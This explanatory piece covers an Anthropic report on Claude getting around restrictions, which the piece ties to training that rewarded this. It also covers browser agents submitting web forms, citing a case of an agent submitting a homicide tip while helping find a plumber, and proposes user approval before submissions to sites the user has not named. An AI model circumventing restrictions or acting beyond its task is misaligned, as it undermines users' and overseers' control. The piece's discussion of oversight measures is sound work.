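Anthropic is also changing its training by fixing or removing exercises that reward Claude for getting around restrictions, though it concedes that training alone may not be enough. Sydney Von Arx, who leads the AI safety group Nightingale Collective, wants Anthropic to investigate the causes more deeply, according to the Vietnamese news article *Mô hình AI của Anthropic vượt giới hạn*.

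### Agents that customers use

Anthropic's report announces no change to web access in its customer products. Lior points out that several available agents already click through websites and fill in forms, including Anthropic's own browser extension, Claude in Chrome. Users want these agents to submit things, so a ban on the internet or on forms would defeat their purpose.

Lior also proposes that somebody check whatever an AI company sends into the real world. That is difficult in testing, where, according to ITmedia, Anthropic runs a task hundreds or thousands of times and a person could not read every form. A customer's agent submits far fewer forms, and the customer knows the task, so someone who had asked for help finding a plumber would notice a homicide tip awaiting approval.

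Separate rules for reading and submitting would limit approval fatigue. The browser could let the agent read any site but require the user's approval before it submits a form on a site the user hasn't named for the task. If Dana tells her assistant to book a table at a named restaurant, it could send the booking without a prompt, but it would have to ask before submitting a form to the police. It would also have to ask before requesting quotes from five plumbers she hadn't named, which is a nuisance, but five prompts are few enough for her to read.
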